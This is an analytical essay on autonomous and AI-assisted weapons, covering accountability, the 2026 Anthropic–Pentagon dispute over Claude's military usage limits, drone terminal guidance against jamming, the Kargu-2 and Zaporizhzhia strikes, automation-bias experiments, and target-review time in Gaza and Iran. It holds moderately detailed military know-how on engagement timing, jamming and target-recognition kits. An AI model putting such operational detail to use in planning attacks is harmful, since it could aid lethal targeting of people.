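| Machines cannot decide how much harm is excessive | Mixed | They can give an answer, but someone must still choose the values behind it |
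| Nobody would answer for unlawful deaths | Responsibility | Still a problem, though states could change the law |
| People should decide who dies | Authority | Unaffected by better software |

Human Rights Watch pointed out that criminal responsibility normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. An autonomous weapon can kill civilians, but it has no intentions that a court could judge, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Its commander may not have ordered or expected the attack. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but this rule does not clearly apply if the machine cannot commit a crime.

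Victims would also struggle to sue. The US government is presumptively immune from such lawsuits, and so are contractors that follow its specifications without deliberately misleading it. A fund could compensate families without proof of fault, but it would not establish who was to blame.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a person can be responsible without controlling each engagement. This is convincing when a commander sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded town, because she could have foreseen the result. It is less convincing when a weapon with an excellent record does something nobody expected. Better software should make unlawful deaths rarer, but it may also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for each one.

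Human Rights Watch seems to have overstated the obstacles to accountability by calling them "insurmountable". Governments wrote these rules and could rewrite them, for example by making whoever activates a weapon responsible for everything it attacks. Officers might then refuse to use weapons they did not understand. Without such a change, the gap in responsibility may make autonomous weapons more attractive to a government that wants to avoid blame.

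The belief that people should decide who dies is not good evidence that they will, because an army can reject the belief, or accept it and merely have a person approve each strike in a hurry. The belief is better evidence that people will keep choosing the aims of a war. Political leaders generally want to choose those aims themselves, and better target recognition gives them no reason to stop.

Human Rights Watch predicted that once armies had weapons that could obey the law only in special settings, such as deserts or under the sea, they would use them more widely, as happened with cluster munitions. Supporters had defended cluster munitions as lawful against isolated military targets, but armies used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is a fair warning about portable weapons such as drones, but it applies much less to the C-RAM, which has a narrow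 task and stays at the base it defends.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, involved arguments about both capability and authority. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used its model.

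In autumn 2025, while negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two restrictions. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that, after months of talks, Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either.

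Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that the weapons needed oversight and safeguards that did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

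By fully autonomous weapons, Amodei meant weapons that choose and attack their targets with no human in the loop at all. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, or to using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. His limit therefore did not rule out the arrangement that worries Davidovic and Bode, in which software proposes targets and a person approves them with little thought.

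The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes both remarks in its order.

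The Pentagon also gave operational reasons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

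The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the institute, said a company could decline the government's business but could not expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

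This is a serious argument about who should set the limits, but it doesn't rebut Amodei's claim about reliability, because officials can have the right to use a weapon that doesn't work well enough. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

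On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, and wrote that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin nevertheless accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

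The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to label Anthropic a risk after the company refused to allow the two uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

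On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

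The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to move its classified work to other companies' models by October. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have little effect on whether the Pentagon builds autonomous weapons, especially since many such weapons need no language model. The courts were ruling on how the government treated a supplier, not on whether AI was reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.

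## Whether speed and jamming remove people from the decision

Armed forces already use some weapons that fire without anyone approving each attack. They usually do so because some incoming attacks are too fast for a person to respond to, or because jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone before the drone reaches its target. Neither reason depends on machines having good judgement.

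The table covers six kinds of weapon now in service. It lists only what happens after a person has switched the weapon on or marked a target.

| Weapon | What the machine does | Against what | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a gun that is a ship's last defence | Detects, ranks and shoots | Fast objects heading for the ship | The air close to the ship | Seconds per attack, while the mode is on |
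| Aegis, a US Navy combat system, in automatic mode | Detects, ranks and shoots | Anti-ship cruise missiles | The air around the ship | Seconds to a minute or two per attack |
| Tank protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy | Detects, ranks and shoots | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | Close to the tank | Less than a second or two per attack |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Searches, picks a radar and dives | Radars on chosen frequencies | An area the user sets | Up to nine hours |
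| Drones with terminal guidance | Follows and hits a marked target | Mostly vehicles and positions | The last one or two kilometres | About a minute at most |
| Interceptor drones with AI homing | Pursues and hits | Attack drones | The sky over the defended area | The final pursuit |

### How many seconds a person has

Suppose a ship's radar first picks up a missile 25 km away. The missile arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds if it flies at 900 metres per second.

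The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking, because their missile needs time to reach the attacker. Suppose the crew's missile averages 600 metres per second, and tracking the attacker and alerting the crew together take ten seconds.

| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Latest launch to hit it 10 km away | 33 s after detection | Immediately |
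| Time left for a person | 23 s | None |
| Latest launch to hit it 5 km away | 58 s after detection | 14 s after detection |
| Time left for a person | 48 s | 4 s |

In 23 seconds, an officer can check the object's speed, height and heading and cancel the launch if something looks wrong, but she cannot call anyone for a second opinion. If four missiles arrive together, she has about six seconds for each. With four seconds or less, she can do little more than decide whether to press the button.

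People have to make most of the decisions before the radar detects anything. They decide what speed and flight path count as a threat, which airspace airliners and friendly aircraft are using, and when to switch on the automatic mode. That last decision is probably the most important, because a mode that is safe in the open ocean may be dangerous near a busy airport.

Boulanin and Verbruggen found that air defence systems generally have one mode in which an operator approves every launch and another in which the operator supervises and can abort. They assumed that guns like the Phalanx normally use the supervised mode, though armed forces publish little about this. For longer-range systems such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on the threat. Aegis can attack as well as defend, but its fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship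 cruise missiles.

The power to abort is of little use at close range. If a gun opens fire when the missile is 2 km away, the supervisor has about seven seconds against the slower missile and two against the faster one. Tank crews have even less time. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, a protection system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. All 17 designs they examined therefore run the whole engagement without human approval, although the crew can switch them off.

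More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the Aegis system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, who were under stress and expected an attack, mistook the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, for a warplane diving toward them and shot it down. Patriot batteries also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

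Sentry guns use similar technology but leave far more time for a decision. South Korea's Super aEgis II can detect a person 3 km away in daylight, a distance that takes 33 minutes to walk at 1.5 metres per second. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode that requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the company said all its customers used that mode. This is one manufacturer's statement from 2017 or earlier, but it suggests that armies may keep human approval when they have time for it, even if the weapon can fire without it.

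Technology can also give people more time. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones and AI to recognise aircraft and missiles by their sound. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, says a station can detect a cruise missile up to 6.9 km away and that the warning usually appears on the army's shared map within 12 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 3.6 km in that time, so a station 100 km from the city under attack would still give air defence crews more than five minutes' warning.

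### The Harpy's nine hours

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Radar crews often switch off their equipment because its signals attract such weapons, so the Harpy waits overhead and attacks, without further human approval, when a radar starts transmitting. A person could approve each dive over a radio link, but the enemy might jam the link, or the radar might go silent again before the answer arrived.

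The user's choices before launch have to hold for up to nine hours, during which nobody needs to check what is next to the radar. The main safeguard is that the target is unusual. Rešlová's case study in the Red Cross's online casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article from The Verge in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child in the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar. But a camera and image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

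Rešlová also includes the ICRC's 2021 summary of how armies were using autonomous weapons. Armies mostly used them against certain types of military object, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians, and under close supervision. The Harpy fits the first condition much better than the others. The ICRC worried that armies wanted to use such weapons against more kinds of target, for longer, and in cities.

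### Jamming and the last kilometre

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers by radio. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the drone's receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands. CSIS reports that Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each protecting a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers work over much greater distances. Ukraine's jamming often disrupts its own drones too.

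The pilot may lose control near the target because of jamming, or because a hill or building blocks the signal as the drone descends. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

Terminal guidance deals with all of these problems, because the drone needs no commands once its software is tracking the target on camera. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described such drones as an adaptation to jamming and noted that they still relied on people to tell targets apart. Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet loitering munitions in mid to late 2023.

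With the VGI-9, one of Ukraine's most widely used guidance systems, the pilot still chooses the target. The pilot flies toward the target area, and if jamming begins on the way, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. After that, the software flies the drone into the target, although the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

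A drone used like this is still semi-autonomous, but software may control it for longer than the jamming requires. A drone flying at 30 metres per second crosses a 250-metre jamming zone in about eight seconds. If the pilot locks on from 1 km away, software controls the drone for 33 seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 60 km/h can travel 550 metres, perhaps into a village, and the pilot cannot call off the attack if the link has failed.

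A New York Times report, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, describes one such strike. A Ukrainian soldier chose a building and flipped a switch to let a drone called the Bumblebee attack it. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept adjusting its course and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. Human-piloted drones had missed the same building. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

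Armies can get around jamming without handing control to software. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and is unaffected by radio jamming. The cable has drawbacks, but it lets the pilot stay in control until impact.

Terminal guidance also brings armies close to letting software choose the target. The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes a kit the size of a bar of soap that can detect targets from 1 km away and lock onto them. According to CSIS, the kit recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, and also civilian cars and minivans. Users can also upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a zone, with no communication after launch. Once a drone has a camera, a computer and software that recognises vehicles, removing the pilot's confirmation may take little extra hardware, but making the resulting weapon reliable is much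 harder.

### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The most quoted figure about terminal guidance also comes from Bondar's report, which says the technology raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. This is based on agreement among several people at different Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not on a measured trial, and some of the companies had guidance systems to sell.

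How much guidance improves the success rate depends on the pilots it is compared with. Frontline operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025) reports that guidance raises the rate from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, which makes a strike about 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. CSIS reports three to four times.

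The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 before their pilots find a target. The other 60 lock on, and 45 hit. The guidance software has a success rate of 75 per cent, but only 45 per cent of the launched drones hit anything. Crews may also save guided drones for easier or more valuable targets. A hit does not always destroy the target, either. CSIS says operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at a tank's weakest point.

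Even so, the incentive to use the technology is strong. An army needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent success rate, but fewer than two at 75 per cent. Training is also quicker, since soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in less than a day. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share.

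No published trial from 2026 appears to confirm or correct the hit rate. The available evidence is mostly about recognising targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published in early 2026, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that good pilots could see. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, said its model identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure is a confidence score from a company selling the product, and it does not measure how often drones hit.

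These results help explain why terminal guidance has spread faster than software that chooses targets. Following a truck that a pilot has marked is much easier than finding the right truck in a cluttered landscape.

### Drones that hunt drones

Machines may take over more of the engagement in air defence against drones. Ukraine once relied on machine guns, jamming and missiles to stop Russia's Shahed attack drones, and in August 2025 it began deploying interceptor drones flown by people. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that AI is now taking over from those pilots. By June 2026, AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones.

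This is a small number for a war in which Russia launches drones in large waves, and it does not show how many interceptors found their targets without help. Euromaidan Press describes interceptors that lock on to a target and pursue it, but a person may still choose the target.

The time available suggests that a person could keep that choice in many cases. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at 50 metres per second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, and a jet-powered drone at 150 metres per second takes almost three. Both leave enough time to confirm that an object is hostile. But steering one small drone into another at high speed is difficult, and a person can fly only one interceptor at a time, so defenders run short of pilots in a large attack.

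Jet drones will make that harder. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of them by late September. Russia planned to spend heavily on making more. The 55 per cent figure covers air defence generally, so it can't be used as a hit rate for AI-guided interceptors.

Interceptors also raise fewer legal problems than drones that attack ground targets. An interceptor's target has nobody on board and doesn't look like most civilian aircraft, although debris can still fall on people. An army could accept full automation for interceptors but refuse to let the same software find and attack trucks.

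### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, many news outlets reported that a drone may have hunted people without human control for the first time. Their source was a UN panel of experts on Libya, which described a March 2020 offensive by the UN-backed government's forces against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The government forces had Turkish support and weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM.

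Rešlová quotes the panel as writing that armed drones, loitering munitions or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The first sentence leaves unclear which weapon carried out which attack. The second describes what the weapons could do but doesn't establish that the link was off when any of them struck. A pilot might have marked a target before the link went down, as pilots do with terminal guidance in Ukraine. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that a drone used machine learning to attack on its own. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, partly because the government's forces were also using howitzers and long-range missiles, which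 makes it hard to trace casualties to one weapon.

The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the claim and said an operator has to press a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said that people also control the drone's navigation to its target. But he acknowledged that Turkey could field an autonomous version. An engineer who had worked on the Kargu later told Borsari that it was not programmed to attack without human supervision. Borsari noted in his CEPA article that the UN panel had provided no evidence that anyone had used an autonomous mode.

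All three men had reasons to deny it. STM's marketing also makes the denials harder to assess. STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargu drones detected a mock vehicle and a group of people, then automatically split up to attack both. That year STM also called another version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" while explaining that the drone had made its test attack "under operator control".

Nobody has shown that the Kargu-2 chose a target itself in Libya, though it may have been able to. Kallenborn pointed out that the drone looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it, so witnesses on the ground could not have told the difference. Investigators would need the drone's settings, its software or a record of its radio signals.

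### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had better evidence after a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing a student and two men. Kramer reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

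Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia computing modules inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so experts could see its stored terrain images, which were used for navigation, and code listing the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise.

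All of these findings come from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article included no picture of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but it denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track resold devices. Still, the absence of an antenna is strong evidence that nobody was controlling a drone's final approach.

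The drone's flight was "guided entirely by AI", but Russian operators reportedly chose the gas station, and the software then looked for propane tanks there. This is closer to terminal guidance than to a drone that searches a city for its own targets. People also made the decision that most needs justifying, which was to attack a gas station in a city.

The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded before reaching its target, so the software did not mistake the victims for propane tanks. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building or called off the attack. The case is evidence of a danger that exists even when people choose the target and the software recognises it correctly.

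In other cases the machine has more freedom, but the evidence is weaker. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of the V2U, the Russian drone discussed earlier. The analysts found no components for operator control and reported that the drones chose targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a drone chose its own target, because one that dives at a truck may have had orders to attack that truck.

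In June 2026 a Ukrainian developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that Ukraine had gone further in an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that ten drones entered an area, cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without a person's approval. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that troops later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there, and that Ukraine had not widely adopted the technology. The claim comes from one person in the defence industry, and finding wreckage does not show which weapon caused it.

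If his account is accurate, machines had chosen and killed soldiers well before the Zaporizhzhia attack. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reported no known deaths from those tests as of August.

### Which pressures go beyond a narrow task

Some engagements happen too quickly for a person to take part, as with tank protection systems. But the attacks that leave only seconds to respond usually come from missiles and rockets, which machines can recognise by their speed and path, so a commander can decide in advance to stop all such objects. The need to respond quickly to missiles doesn't require an army to let software choose which buildings to bomb.

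Jamming usually cuts off the pilot after the pilot has chosen a target. It can also affect that choice if an army wants to attack something it cannot see before losing the link. A drone hunting for mobile rocket launchers 50 km behind the front, for example, may be out of contact when it finds one. Its users must then accept the software's choice, find another way to communicate or give up the attack.

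Some armies may also choose to have no link to an operator at all, rather than use software only as a backup when jamming begins. Ukrainian defence adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov examined a captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The enemy could not jam it or trace it by radio, but nobody could correct it or call it back.

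The shortage of soldiers may be the strongest reason to go further. Fedorov said that robots and drones should do the fighting "whenever possible" to save soldiers' lives (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). But removing soldiers from the front does not by itself remove them from decisions. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but CSIS reports that people controlled all the machines remotely.

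An army with too few operators as well as too few infantry has more reason to let drones attack without confirmation. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones and needs 30 seconds to confirm each target. If all ten find something at once, the last drone waits almost five minutes for its turn. The army can launch the drones at intervals, train more operators or skip confirmation. Skipping it becomes more attractive if the targets are moving, or if the enemy is hunting operators, as Russia's Rubicon drone unit does.

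Amy McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that such incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Rivalry adds to the pressure, since each side may fear that the other will remove the delay first. But an army gains little from saving 30 seconds if its drones then attack decoys, wrecks or its own troops. For now, recognition errors limit this delegation more than a lack of suitable computers does.

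That limit may not last long. A Ukrainian drone developer who goes by Walrus told Euromaidan Press in early 2026 that both sides already had drones that could work without a pilot but did not use them widely. He expected wider use within 18 months, or by about autumn 2027.

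## Whether a person who approves targets changes the outcome

Armies that use software to find targets generally still require a person to approve each strike. This requirement changes the outcome only if that person sometimes refuses, and refuses the right strikes. Davidovic thinks AI agents will leave approvers too little to judge, and Hill and Gerras think approvers will run out of time. Both predictions depend on how people respond to targets presented by a machine, and the evidence on that comes from accidents, a few experiments, and the wars in Gaza and Iran.

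### What the Patriot crews saw in 2003

The computer in a Patriot air defence battery classifies the objects on its radar. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began tracking a British Tornado jet descending to land in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

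The crew had about 60 seconds to decide. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database adds that they were inexperienced and had no direct link to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this term refers to a battery working without its usual communications, and a person still decided to fire.

American investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They blamed the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry accepted that the crew had obeyed the rules but criticised the rules themselves. It thought the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were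 too loose for the threat Iraq posed, so a jet coming in to land could meet them. It also found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado.

A person could therefore have saved the aircraft by holding fire. But nothing on the screen gave the crew a reason to do so, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

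In April 2003 the Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement among three groups offers little protection if they all rely on similar radar data. If each group misses one error in five, all three will miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 per cent of the time when they all trust the same false track.

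Better technology has not ended such accidents. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Researchers can measure automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine, by giving people wrong advice on purpose. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest such experiment with a military task. It tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

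Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. After they answered, an adviser usually made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. Each person did ten rounds, after five practice rounds with feedback.

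People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the picture was harder to read or when they had done badly in practice. Human advisers persuaded slightly more people than AI advisers when both were well tested, but AI advisers persuaded more when both were still in training.

The main finding was that people's willingness to follow the AI's advice varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background would change their answer on the AI's advice 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most, so a little knowledge may make people too trusting.

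These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which was sometimes the right thing to do. The participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 right when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained analysts.

A later experiment tested people more like those who will do this work. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

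In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. But these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This finding is less convincing. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the figure would mean people almost never took good advice. It probably includes many cases where someone had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

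The cadets seemed to be right to focus on how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often when it was described as well tested, whereas it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the results, but they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of practice rounds correct, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the estimates above take this into account.

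The experiment may underestimate the problem in war, because the cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Real targeting software often presents its answer first. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when software fails to show people something important.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their subjects were cadets rather than serving officers, and the researchers recommend similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers and non-commissioned officers. Lushenko surveyed officers but did not test whether they would notice when the AI was wrong.

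### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and therefore as possible bombing targets. In an investigation for +972 Magazine, excerpted by Longreads (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham described how the army used it. One of his sources said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions, and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

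According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. Common Dreams reports that a second source, called B., told Abraham that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds".

The army disputes this account. It said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law, according to The Conversation. It also described the system as a tool for managing intelligence, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that the army rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

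The army describes what analysts must do and the sources describe what they did, so these accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Without the army's records, outsiders can't tell how common 20-second checks were.

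If commanders did set the required level of confidence, their decision affected everyone on the list. Santoro would prefer this to leaving each case to a tired officer, but it also means the person who approved each strike had less to decide.

A short check can catch only the mistakes it looks for. Suppose software marks 100 people as fighters, but ten of them are civilians, eight men and two women. An officer who checks only that each target is male will remove the two women and approve the eight civilian men. A human has then approved every strike, but the share of civilians on the list has fallen only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

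RUSI suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce many targets and fatigue contributed to shallow reviews. Training might reduce automation bias, but it won't help much if an officer's superiors keep asking for more targets. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who called it "not feasible at all" for people to check each target the software produced.

### How much time 1,000 targets leave

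The United States used AI to select targets on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran. Its Maven system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to do it, according to remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

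As described earlier, Maven and Claude reportedly generated about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to TechYes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the technology had raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models could raise it to 5,000.

At 1,000 targets a day, one person working around the clock would have about 86 seconds to review each target. Thirty people dividing the targets among them on the same schedule would have about 43 minutes for each.

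| People reviewing at the same time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 43 minutes | 9 minutes |

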